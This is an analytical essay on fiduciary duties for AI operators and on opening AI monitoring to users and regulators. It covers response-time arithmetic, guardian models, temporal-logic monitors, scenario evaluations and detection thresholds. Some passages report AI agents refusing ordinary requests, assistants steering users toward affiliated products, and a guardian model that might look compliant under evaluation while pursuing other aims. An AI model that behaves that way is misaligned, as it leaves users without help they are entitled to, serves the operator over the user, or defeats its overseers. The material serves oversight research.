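# User visibility and regulator access for AI monitoring: acting quickly on breaches of fiduciary duty

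## Fiduciary duties and AI systems

A fiduciary is a person or company that holds power over another's interests and must by law use it for the other's benefit. Trustees, lawyers, doctors, investment advisers and company directors are common examples. AI systems now do some of the same work. They give financial and medical advice, book and buy things for people, and receive confidences that users might otherwise have shared only with a therapist. Several legal scholars and philosophers have therefore argued that the companies behind these systems should owe users fiduciary duties. One group of them also proposed that the monitoring system (the software, people and procedures that watch a deployed AI system for signs of trouble) should be visible to users and open to regulators, so that someone can step in quickly when a company breaches its duties.

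The law imposes fiduciary duties where an ordinary contract protects people poorly. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two justifications. The first is that patients give doctors power over their bodies and clients give advisers power over their money, which leaves them vulnerable, so the law adds protection beyond the good faith it expects in any sale. The second, from law and economics, is that no contract can cover everything an expert might do, and most clients cannot afford to monitor the expert. The law therefore sets broad duties, and a court decides afterwards whether the expert kept them.

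Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, finds the same conditions in AI assistants that people use over weeks or months. The developer has discretion over how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users are vulnerable because they cannot see the training data or evaluations, or check whose interests the system serves. They also come to rely on the assistant as they customise it and disclose more to it. These features are not sufficient by themselves (an employer has discretion over its employees' interests without being their fiduciary). For Lange, the deciding factor is an undertaking, express or implied, to act in the user's interest, on which the user reasonably relies. A developer gives that undertaking by designing an assistant to present itself as attentive and concerned, and small print to the contrary does not cancel it.

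This is probably the most contestable step in Lange's argument, since a company could answer that a warm tone is a matter of style, not a promise. But Lange's test also covers the system's purpose, how much disclosure it invites, and how long the company intends people to use it. A general-purpose assistant with custom instructions and months of personal context meets all three of these criteria.

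### The four duties

The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary to put its own or a third party's interests ahead of those of the person served. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, imagine a travel-booking agent that reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. A fiduciary can breach this duty without causing harm. Lange notes that a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds. A monitoring system that checks only for harm to users will therefore miss some breaches of loyalty.

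A fiduciary also owes a duty of care, which means acting competently and finding out what one needs to know to do so. For example, a chatbot might confirm the distorted beliefs of a user prone to delusions over several weeks. No single exchange would look alarming, and the user would be poorly placed to notice the problem, but the pattern might show up in the data the company holds across many users. Lange argues that a developer who could detect such a pattern and does not look is in breach, whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm. On this reading, the duty of care comes close to a duty to run a monitoring system. Lange concedes that companies would have to observe their users more closely to learn what this duty requires them to know.

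The duty of candour requires a fiduciary to tell the people it serves the facts they need to protect their interests, including later changes. Lange's example is Replika, an app that gives people an AI companion. After an undisclosed update changed the companion's behaviour, the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose roughly fivefold.

The duty of confidentiality allows a fiduciary to use and share entrusted information only for the benefit of the person served and with their consent. The operator of a shopping agent would breach this duty by mining users' purchases for competitive intelligence. Genasci Smith and colleagues treat this case as a breach of loyalty, comparing it to a lawyer who trades shares using what a client has revealed. Lange's list of duties omits confidentiality but includes good faith, which limits the grounds on which a developer may revise a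 system that people already use. How the duties are classified matters little as long as someone owes each obligation.

### Who owes them

No AI system is itself a legal fiduciary. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that software has no legal personhood or assets, so a court could neither enforce a duty against it nor collect damages from it. Benthall and Shekman use "Fiduciary AI" to mean an AI system that upholds the duties of its operator, the company that runs the deployed system and controls its behaviour.

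Some operators of AI systems already owe fiduciary duties. An investment adviser who hands portfolio decisions to software still owes them, as does a doctor or lawyer who relies on software. Courts and legislators have gradually developed the broad duties into specific ones, several of which concern records. Benthall and Shekman list investment advisers' duty to keep books and trustees' duty to account to beneficiaries. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 extends fiduciary duty to intermediaries that broker the exchange of personal data between individuals and businesses.

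Scholars want to bind the makers of general assistants, companions and shopping agents to fiduciary duties, but United States law mostly does not do so yet. During a 2019 debate on the LPE Project blog, one contributor observed that no court had recognised an "information fiduciary" under the common law. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will do so without legislation, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users have no such control over a developer. They want Congress to create the status by statute, starting with health care and finance. Their model is the 1974 law on employee pensions, which binds a company only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Lange's argument from undertakings would cover more companies, but Lange uses it to describe how developers should organise themselves and leaves individual legal remedies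 aside.

Proposals also differ on which company should owe these duties when one firm trains a model and another deploys it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would bind both. Lange would assign the duties by control, so whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever runs the monitoring owes care. *AI Agents are not ready* explains that this is difficult in practice because trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an agent does. A regulator tracing one booking that breached the duty of loyalty might have to question several companies.

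### The 2025 proposal

The idea of opening the monitoring system to users and regulators comes from Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*. Their subject is brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn neural signals into commands, and the large AI models that interpret those signals. In their main example a paralysed person moves a robotic arm. The system picks up the conscious intention to reach for an object, and also earlier preparatory activity of which the person is not yet aware. A system that its makers had tuned purely for performance might start the movement before the person had decided to make it. The user could hardly check, because the interpretation is probabilistic and takes milliseconds. (The authors are clear that present devices are much cruder. Consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states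 such as stress or focus.)

The proposal has five layers of governance. The technical layer is a guardian model, a second AI system that checks the first one's proposed actions against fiduciary rules. The institutional layer is human review, for instance by a neuroethics committee that regularly evaluates the device. The legal layer consists of binding duties with remedies for breach. The corporate layer would use forms such as public benefit corporations and data trusts, which weaken the profit motive. The international layer would coordinate standards between countries.

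The proposal about access belongs to the institutional layer. It calls for continuous monitoring to catch drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour away from what was approved or promised. For example, an interface might gradually favour readings of brain signals that increase engagement. Or its sensors might degrade, and the model might begin by usefully filling in missing signals and end up fabricating them. Under the proposal, these monitoring systems "should be transparent to users and accessible to regulators" to allow swift intervention.

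They say very little about how to do this. They name no regulator, describe no procedure for access and set no deadline, and the only support they cite at that point is a paper on monitoring clinical AI. The terms "accessible" and "transparent" are equally vague. "Accessible" could mean standing access, a regulator's continuing ability to read or query monitoring data without a new request each time, or it could mean a right to ask for an annual report.

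Their model amendment to California's consumer privacy law goes a little further. It would require companies to continuously monitor any AI agent that interprets neural data. Its clause on outside scrutiny would require a company to make its system's substantial decisions explainable enough for regulators, auditors or consumers to judge whether the system acted in the consumer's best interests. A regulator could use that clause to ask why a device did a particular thing, but it is much less clear that the regulator could read the monitoring data. Without that data, the regulator may not know which decision to ask about.

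### The dispute over information fiduciaries

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin introduced the wider idea of information fiduciaries in 2014, before today's assistants, with online platforms in mind. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, defined an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties about information because of the relationship in which they obtained it. Online companies keep their operations secret and encourage trust, and their users cannot monitor what happens to the data. Balkin allowed that these companies' duties might be narrower than a doctor's. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, restated the case in terms of users' dependence on companies that use personal data to predict and control what people do.

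Later work extended the idea from data to conduct. Benthall and Shekman turned it into a six-step procedure for designing or auditing a system. The designer establishes the context, identifies the people served, assesses their interests, combines those interests where they differ, and then tests the system for loyalty and care. They say the procedure may be necessary for legal compliance but is never sufficient. Lange applied fiduciary theory to the developer's continuing control over an assistant, and Genasci Smith and colleagues applied it to agents that spend a user's money.

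*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) makes the best-known case against Balkin. Its central objection is that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders because advertisers provide the revenue. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Pozen added that American law already prohibits unfair, deceptive and fraudulent commercial practices, and that reformers would do better to enforce those laws more vigorously than to announce a new norm against betraying users. Pozen also worried about the "grand bargain" proposed by Balkin and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in which companies that accepted fiduciary status would escape a wide range of state and local privacy laws. He thought a light-touch reform that Mark Zuckerberg found interesting might also reduce support for tougher ones, such as breaking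 up Facebook.

Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers the objection that companies' duties to users would conflict with their duties to shareholders. Delaware law, which governs most of these companies' internal affairs, requires directors to act within the law, and directors who intentionally make a company violate its obligations are liable even if the violation was profitable. Financial firms have long owed duties to both clients and shareholders, and Tuch finds no court that considered those duties to be in conflict. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* goes further and finds a duty to users in existing corporate law.

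Tuch seems right about the law, and the two sides are closer than they sound. Pozen claimed that shareholders win wherever directors have legal discretion, and a duty to users removes that discretion only if it is precise. But Tuch's answer also depends on somebody discovering the breach, because the threat of liability does little to restrain a director who expects nobody to notice.

Lange's reply to Khan and Pozen is narrower and concedes more. It drops the claim about platforms in general and covers only assistants in extended use, where the company has invited users' reliance. This answers one of Khan and Pozen's side arguments, that Facebook does not give users individual advice as a doctor would, because an assistant often does. Lange accepts that the conflict of interest is structural and asks for structural measures, such as separating the staff responsible for engagement from those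 who design what users experience. Under Lange's proposal, a company that cannot keep its interest in engagement from shaping the system must stop the conflicted activity. Lange intends the proposal to complement regulation and competition policy, but a legislature could still substitute one for the other.

Lange's reply leaves the objection about enforcement mostly unanswered. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that users cannot enforce fiduciary duties through lawsuits because they cannot see when they are being steered, and the loss on any one booking is usually small. Disclosure helps only people with the time and skill to weigh it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, with deadlines based on severity.

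### Response time

Whether any of these arrangements allows "swift" intervention depends on response time, the time from the start of a breach to its effective correction. It is a sum of four parts:

response time = detection + reporting + decision + enforcement

Detection lasts from the start of the breach until someone notices it. Reporting lasts until someone with the power to act learns of the breach, and the decision stage lasts until that person chooses a remedy. Enforcement lasts until the system stops mistreating users, which may be well after an order to stop. If a system's behavior drifts slowly, months can pass before anyone files a report, and those months count because the total time is measured from the start of the breach.

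Kolt (2026, *Notre Dame Law Review*) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. When a brain-computer interface acts in milliseconds, a regulator cannot stop a single action and can only prevent it from recurring. The larger the scale at which a system operates, the more harm each day of delay causes.

Suppose a booking agent begins steering users to affiliated hotels. In this invented example, the operator notices after 30 days and reports it 3 days later, the regulator takes 40 days to decide, and the correction takes another 7. Response time is 80 days, during which the agent makes 800,000 bookings at 10,000 a day. Giving the regulator standing access would save only the 3 days of reporting if its staff still learned of the problem when the operator did. If they read the data well enough to spot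 the steering on day 10, response time would fall to 57 days, including the 40 the regulator takes to decide.

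## Why a company's own monitoring is not enough

In the booking example, the operator noticed the steering after 30 days and reported it 3 days later. A real operator might never look for it, or might find it and not report it. The argument for giving outsiders access to monitoring data starts from that possibility. Some harms are visible to the operator but not to users, and the operator may be making money from the behaviour that causes them.

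### Harm that users cannot see

Users miss some harm because each person's share of it is tiny. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser (an automated service that manages clients' investments), offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce the client's tax bill. Buying the same investment back too soon, known as a wash sale, reduces that benefit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2018), found that Wealthfront had told these clients it would monitor all their accounts for wash sales but had not done so. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the enrolled accounts. Wealthfront settled without admitting or denying the findings. In a statement quoted in the magazine Financial Advisor, it said the average client's annual yield from harvesting was 5.67% instead of 5.8%. Hardly any client would notice that difference, but Wealthfront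 had every account's trades and could have counted the wash sales at any time.

Other harm is rare or slow. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors worked. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Someone who starts three conversations a day could easily go a year without encountering it. At a rate of one in two thousand, an operator handling a million conversations a day would have 500 cases a day to study.

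Users' complaints would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. These conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, since the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards.

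High ratings for harmful conversations matter because companies use ratings to train and evaluate their systems. Lange treats user satisfaction as an imperfect proxy for users' interests, so relying on it is at first only a lapse of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading and keeps using them because correcting them would reduce engagement. Retention measures tied to revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. A company that monitors its assistant with the same measures it profits from may mistake a harmful pattern for success.

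### The duty to know

Lange calls a company's duty to look for harmful patterns among its users an "obligation to know". American investment advisers already have a similar obligation. Under the SEC's interpretation of their duties (Federal Register, 2019), the duty of care includes monitoring as often as the client's best interest requires, within the scope of the agreed relationship. An adviser who charges a regular fee on a client's assets has to monitor quite extensively, while one who sells a single financial plan probably doesn't have to monitor at all. By analogy, a company would owe a good deal of monitoring to people who use its assistant for months, but very little to people who use a tool once.

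People will dispute how much monitoring is reasonable, because the company knows the costs and has a motive to exaggerate them. Lange proposes that a company claiming monitoring is infeasible should have to submit that claim to reviewers with no commercial tie to the company. The reviewers would see the training data, monitoring infrastructure and cost models, and could publish what they found.

Lange also identifies a loophole. A company could choose an architecture in which nobody can detect the harmful patterns, such as by encrypting conversations so that its own staff and software cannot read them, and then cite user privacy as the reason. Under Lange's test, the design legitimately limits what the duty of care requires if the company adopted it to protect privacy, but evades that duty if the company adopted it to avoid detecting the patterns.

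This test is hard to apply because one design can serve both purposes, and the company can record the more flattering one. Lange relies on documented protocols for responding to problems that monitoring finds, so that the company's reasons can be reviewed. These protocols would help most if the company wrote them before the decision and included the alternatives it rejected. The Claude study also weakens the privacy excuse for any company that already stores conversations on its servers, because it found patterns across a population without publishing anyone's raw conversations. The study does not weaken that excuse for encrypted conversations, which its tool could not read.

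A company with a legal duty to monitor may still fail to do so. In November 2021, SEC examiners published a risk alert on robo-advisers, *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). The firms examined owed fiduciary duties and knew that the SEC could examine them. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021), a law firm's summary of the alert, reports that "nearly all" of them received a deficiency letter, a notice listing what the examiners found wrong. The failings included having no procedures for assessing whether algorithms were performing as intended or whether rebalancing was happening as disclosed. Letters could also concern advertising or registration, so "nearly all" is not the share of firms that failed to test their algorithms.

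### Who finds the incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the broadest attempt to count who discovers AI failures. The study started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Excluding older cases, deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

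They then compared each incident with nine provisions from the European Union's AI Act, its data protection regulation, and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Of the 24 incidents detected by internal monitoring, about 21 (87.5%) counted as fully or partly compliant under the Act, compared with about 24 of the 456 (5.3%) detected by outsiders. The gap was narrower under the NIST framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

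These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Software assigned the compliance ratings using the database's own labels and keywords in incident reports, such as terms about monitoring, recalls and notification. The ratings therefore depend on what reporters chose to mention, and a company with good monitoring could count as having none if no article described it. The 77.1% figure is also not a rate of lawbreaking, because the EU adopted the Act only in June 2024 and no company could have breached it in 2021.

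The comparison between 87.5% and 5.3% is also partly circular. The coding rated compliance with Article 72 by the method of detection as well as by monitoring keywords, so detection by internal monitoring itself counted towards a compliant rating. Mumtaz and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but a significance test cannot correct for this overlap. Their own caveats are that the internal group has only 24 cases and that companies that monitor themselves may simply be better run.

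The database is biased, as the authors acknowledge, because faults that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely become public incidents. The 24 cases are therefore weak evidence of how many problems internal monitoring catches, and they do not show that outsiders find 95% of all AI failures.

The study establishes that outsiders exposed several hundred failures that companies had not made public. Either the companies' monitoring missed these failures, or the companies knew and said nothing. The study cannot show which, though the remedy depends on it. A regulator with access to a company's monitoring system might have learned early about a failure the company knew of. If the monitoring missed the failure, there would have been no alert, and the regulator would have needed the underlying records, or at least to know that nobody was checking.

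Outsiders without access to a company's systems can audit them only in limited ways. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround for a proprietary system: build a second model that mimics it, then explain the mimic. The paper shows that the explanation can change with the choice of mimic, so a company could dispute any finding it disliked. The paper's own method needs no mimic, but it still requires a record of the system's inputs and outputs.

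### Schwab's robo-adviser

In the Schwab case, the company had the relevant information and did not give it to its clients. Charles Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015, and the service kept part of each client's money in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved that cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

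Schwab stated in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, and it advertised no advisory fees and no hidden fees. It did not tell clients that its own analyses showed the cash would make them less money for the same risk under most market conditions. The charges concerned what Schwab said to clients, so its clearest failure was a lack of candour, but the undisclosed motive also raises a problem of loyalty.

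The misleading statements continued from March 2015 to November 2018, and the SEC announced the settlement on 13 June 2022. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, made up of about $52 million in repaid gains and interest and a $135 million penalty. Clients waited more than seven years from the launch for an order compensating them. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action alleging that the cash holdings themselves breached Schwab's fiduciary duty (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

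Schwab neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) defends cash as a key part of any sound investment strategy and notes that the SEC acknowledged in its order that the company had addressed the matters years earlier. The statement says clients held the cash in return for paying no advisory fee. This arrangement is defensible if clients know its terms.

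Ordinary technical monitoring would probably not have exposed any of this. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the software malfunctioned or drifted, and a log of its trades would have shown it holding cash as its designers intended. The more useful evidence was in records of how Schwab designed the product. A regulator who had read Schwab's internal analyses in 2015 and compared them with the public disclosures could have found the contradiction years before the settlement. A record of how Schwab set the cash percentages would have helped reveal the motive. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount depended on "how much money the company wanted to make". Lange's proposed audit trail is meant to capture this sort of choice by recording the basis for each decision that affects users. The bank's earnings on the cash would have shown the regulator how large the conflict was.

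Clients could presumably see the cash in their accounts, but not what it cost them. Schwab could have shown each client the expected return with and without the cash, and how much its bank earned on the cash. Some clients would have left, and others would have accepted the cost. An outside researcher could have estimated the cost from the portfolios, but would not have learned that Schwab had already calculated it.

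If a legislature had worded regulators' right of access to cover only the live monitoring system, that right would not have covered the most useful documents in the Schwab case, which were analyses of the product's design.

### Whether scrutiny makes companies look less

The Schwab case also suggests an argument against outside access. Schwab's own analyses became evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company not to run any. Wealthfront, which had failed to monitor, paid a penalty of $250,000, while Schwab paid $187 million. The difference probably reflects the different conduct and the sums involved, but it would do little to persuade that lawyer that a company is safer knowing about its own problems. Wealthfront's promise to monitor also got it into trouble, so a company might decide to promise less.

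Companies could also respond to scrutiny by keeping fewer records or by monitoring defensively. They might track only measures likely to look good, or set alert thresholds so high that nothing crosses them. Satisfaction ratings would be a convenient choice, because users rated the worrying conversations with Claude favorably.

There is little evidence about how often this happens. The Claude study is a modest counterexample, since Anthropic's researchers looked for harm from their own product and published unflattering results. But Anthropic did this voluntarily and could choose what to release, so the study is not evidence of how a company would behave if a regulator could read everything. The SEC's 2021 examinations show that poor monitoring can persist in firms that a regulator may inspect, but not that inspection caused it. A proper test would compare the same companies' monitoring before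 and after outsiders gained access, which neither the SEC's examinations nor the incident study does.

Defensive behaviour is most worrying where the law punishes a company for what it finds but not for failing to look. Lange's duty to know would change that incentive if someone enforced it. Enforcement may be easier than it sounds, because it is simpler to show that a company never ran a test than to prove a hidden harm. SEC examiners, for example, could report that firms had no procedures for checking their algorithms even if the examiners had not found a client who had lost money. Thin records are a harder problem because a regulator cannot read an analysis that nobody wrote down. A right of access would therefore need to come with a duty to create and keep particular records.

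## Detecting disloyal or careless behaviour

A company that accepts a duty to monitor still has to make "loyalty" and "care" measurable. It has to choose which of the user's interests to protect, which comparison case shows how a faithful adviser would have behaved, how to measure the difference from that case, and how large a difference should require an investigation (the threshold).

An assistant might recommend investment funds, some of which belong to the company that operates it. The client's interest is in getting a suitable fund at a low cost. One useful check is to repeat a client's request with the ownership of the funds hidden or swapped, since a loyal assistant would give the same answer. The metric could be the share of comparable cases in which the assistant recommends the operator's funds, and the threshold could be a rise of a few percentage points. Each choice affects what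 the monitoring can find. If the operator compared this month's recommendations only with last month's, it would miss an assistant that had favoured the operator's funds since launch, because its recommendations would show no change.

In some fields the law already sets part of the standard for judging behaviour. Benthall and Shekman give the example of the prudent investor rule, which ties a trustee's duty of care to modern portfolio theory, an established method for balancing risk against return. An auditor can compare a portfolio with that method instead of guessing what each beneficiary would have wanted. Companion chatbots and general assistants have no such standard, so the operator has to pick one.

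The table gives a possible metric for each duty. The thresholds are illustrations and have no legal standing.

| Duty | Metric | Comparison | Threshold for an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Share of recommendations that favour the owner's products | The same requests with ownership hidden | A gap too large for chance to explain |
| Care | Share of advice given without asking about something essential, such as the client's debts | Similar cases handled by a qualified adviser | More omissions than the adviser makes |
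| Candour | Share of conflicted recommendations that disclose the conflict; days between a material change and notice to users | The operator's own list of conflicts and updates | Any undisclosed conflict |
| Confidentiality | Transfers of user data that the user did not consent to | The consents on file | Any such transfer |

A threshold of zero suits the duties of candour and confidentiality because a single lapse can be a breach. Breaches of loyalty and care mostly have to be detected from rates, since any one recommendation of the owner's fund, for example, may be the right advice.

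European law leaves most of these choices to the company. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require the provider (usually the developer) to run a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. These requirements cover matters such as accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight, but they don't include a duty of loyalty, so a provider could follow its plan exactly without ever counting how often the assistant recommends the owner's fund. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes credit scoring but not investment advice or shopping, so Article 72 wouldn't apply to many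 of these systems anyway.

### Checking each action

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a guardian model for brain-computer interfaces that would check every action before it takes effect. It would block or redirect any action or data transfer that breaks fiduciary rules. Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated situations, such as a request to share neural data. The guardian could also learn by observing how human professionals handle similar requests.

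If the guardian recognises a breach, it blocks the action before it happens, so response time is almost zero. This method suits a ban on sending out raw neural data well, because it is clear whether a transfer breaks the ban. For such rules, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software cannot bypass the rule. The guardian is an untested proposal, and they warn that a model trained on experts' ratings may learn to look compliant during evaluation but pursue a different objective in use.

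The larger difficulty in detecting disloyalty is that a guardian checks one action at a time. Recommending the owner's fund to a particular client is often defensible, so a guardian could approve every such recommendation while the fund's share of the assistant's recommendations rose from 20% to 26%. The operator would also presumably write the guardian's rules, and it has the same conflict of interest in doing so.

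### Rules about the order of events

Some duties depend on the order of events. For example, an adviser with a stake in a fund has to disclose it before the client buys. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a family of algorithms that check such rules, either live or on old logs. TRAC needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor could run it without seeing inside the model.

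TRAC splits the work in two. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step and marks which items on a list of simple facts are true, such as "the assistant disclosed its owner's stake" or "the assistant placed an order". A conventional program then checks those marks against a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the fund assistant, the rule could be:

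(not order) until disclose

After each step, the monitor rewrites the rule as the condition the rest of the log must satisfy. If the assistant has neither disclosed nor ordered, the rule stays the same. If the assistant discloses first, the rule becomes true and the monitor reports that the assistant satisfied it. If the assistant orders first, the rule becomes false, and a later disclosure cannot change that. The monitor then reports the violation and the steps that led to it, so an investigator can check the finding against the conversation.

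The verdict remains "not violated or satisfied yet" until the log shows a violation or satisfaction, which causes trouble for duties without a deadline. One of the paper's examples is a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. However long the company delays, it might still pay tomorrow, so no finite log can show a violation. A duty to tell users "eventually" about a change in their assistant would have the same defect. The duty needs a deadline for a monitor to detect a breach.

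Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three simulated environments: a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and a series of science experiments. They told AI agents to finish a task while obeying rules about the order of events, then compared several ways of finding violations in the logs. Small language models that only labelled events for TRAC matched or beat much larger models that read the whole log and judged it directly. Giving the judging models perfect labels for every step did not reliably improve their results, so their difficulty seems to lie in reasoning about sequences.

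In a further experiment on invented sequences, models had to say whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to near chance. The strongest models handled this simple rule, but on a more complicated rule they got worse as the distance grew. This is a problem for any operator that plans to have a language model read months of conversation and report whether the assistant kept its promises.

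The comparison somewhat favours TRAC because Alamdari and colleagues defined the right answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. The judges worked from descriptions in ordinary English, so any ambiguity counted against them. TRAC's proof of soundness also assumes a perfect labeller, but the language models labelled facts correctly about 98% of the time in the science environment and only 77% to 79% in the delivery environment. Whether an assistant disclosed its owner's stake is also far easier to label than whether its advice was loyal. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that vague requirements are hard to turn into formulas, and that the choice of what to encode reflects whose interests get priority.

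An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations by generating several possible continuations up to three steps ahead. If a violation looks likely, it picks a better alternative, adds a reminder to the prompt, or hands over to a model instructed only to obey the rules. For every model in every environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations, and the agents did not get significantly worse at their tasks. This is useful indirect evidence for the guardian model, although loyalty requires much more than obeying delivery rules. Generating several continuations at every step would also probably be too slow for a device that acts in milliseconds.

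### Scenario tests

An operator can also test an assistant before launch, and again after each update, by giving it requests designed to elicit a breach. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) provides a public set of such tests. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepts fiduciary duties. Greenwood proposes that companies building agents on these models promise specific behaviours by contract and then test for them. Each user records spending limits, approved sellers and preferences in a separate file, which largely settles what the user's interest is, at least for shopping.

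The set has 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and 7 for businesses, each with a request and a description of the right response. Seven fixed-rule scorers check narrow questions, such as whether a commission influenced a recommendation. A language model then judges whether the whole response matches the description. In April 2026 Greenwood ran the tests on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with the contract and the user's file in its instructions. The main results were:

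| Check | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment by a language model | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| User had a chance to confirm or correct | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Commission did not influence the advice | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Agent respected a website's machine-readable terms | 4 of 4 | none applicable |
| Agent put the law above company policy | none applicable | 3 of 3 |
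| Agent dealt properly with another fiduciary | none applicable | 1 of 1 |

The perfect score on commissions comes from only three scenarios. In one, a request for a television, the agent passed without explicitly disclosing affiliate relationships, even though the right response included disclosing them. The score of 40 out of 40 for confirmation includes requests with nothing to buy, such as a restaurant recommendation.

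Greenwood reports an earlier problem of this kind. In one scenario, a user asks which project management tool to sign up for, and the agent is supposed to disclose a referral commission. In a December 2025 run, the commission scorer passed the agent with the comment "No compensation detected" without checking anything, because the scenario's data lacked the marker that the scorer looks for. Greenwood changed the code to return "not applicable" in such cases. An operator's dashboard could easily contain the same mistake, so a regulator who sees a 100% loyalty score should ask how many cases it covers.

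All seven failures in the overall judgment were refusals. The agent would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or suggest a restaurant, because it took its list of approved sellers to mean that it could do nothing except buy from them. An operator that measured only self-dealing would have given this agent a perfect loyalty score even though it refused ordinary requests.

These scores are weak evidence of how agents behave in real use. Each scenario is a single request, whereas much of the concern about assistants is over what happens across months. Greenwood ran the language-model judge once and did not measure how much its scores vary, though the list of failed scenarios changed between December and April. Since the scenarios are public, a developer could also train its agent to pass them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes a related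 project with Consumer Reports that also uses a language model to judge loyalty, so the reliability of such judges will matter beyond Greenwood's tests.

### Counting across many users

Population statistics can reveal a pattern that no single conversation contains. Suppose the fund assistant recommends its owner's fund in 20% of comparable cases, and after an update the true rate becomes 26%. The operator samples 1,000 comparable cases a day. Even if nothing had changed, the daily share would vary by chance, with a standard error of

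√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

If the operator sets the alarm at three standard errors above the baseline, the threshold is about 23.8%. If the true rate is 26%, the observed rate has roughly a 94% chance of crossing that threshold on the first day.

With only 100 cases a day, the standard error is 4 points and the threshold rises to 32%. The chance of an alarm on any one day is then only about 8%, so the operator needs to pool several days. Three standard errors shrink to the size of the shift when

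3 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / n) = 0.06, which gives n = 400.

After four days, the chance of crossing the threshold is 50%. The operator needs about 860 cases, or nine days, to raise it to 90%. A small operator, or a regulator with a small sample, therefore takes longer to detect the same breach.

A lower threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. A system that is working properly crosses a one-sided threshold of three standard errors by chance on about 0.135% of days, or roughly once every two years. A regulator testing 1,000 such systems daily would get about 1.35 false alarms a day, nearly 500 a year. With a threshold of two standard errors, the regulator would have an even chance of catching the shift after about 180 cases, but would have around 23 false alarms to investigate every day.

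These figures are optimistic because they assume the cases are independent and the operator knows the 20% baseline exactly. If the baseline came from a single day's sample of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, and the six-point shift would be only 3.4 standard errors. Any noise the operator adds to protect privacy increases the error further.

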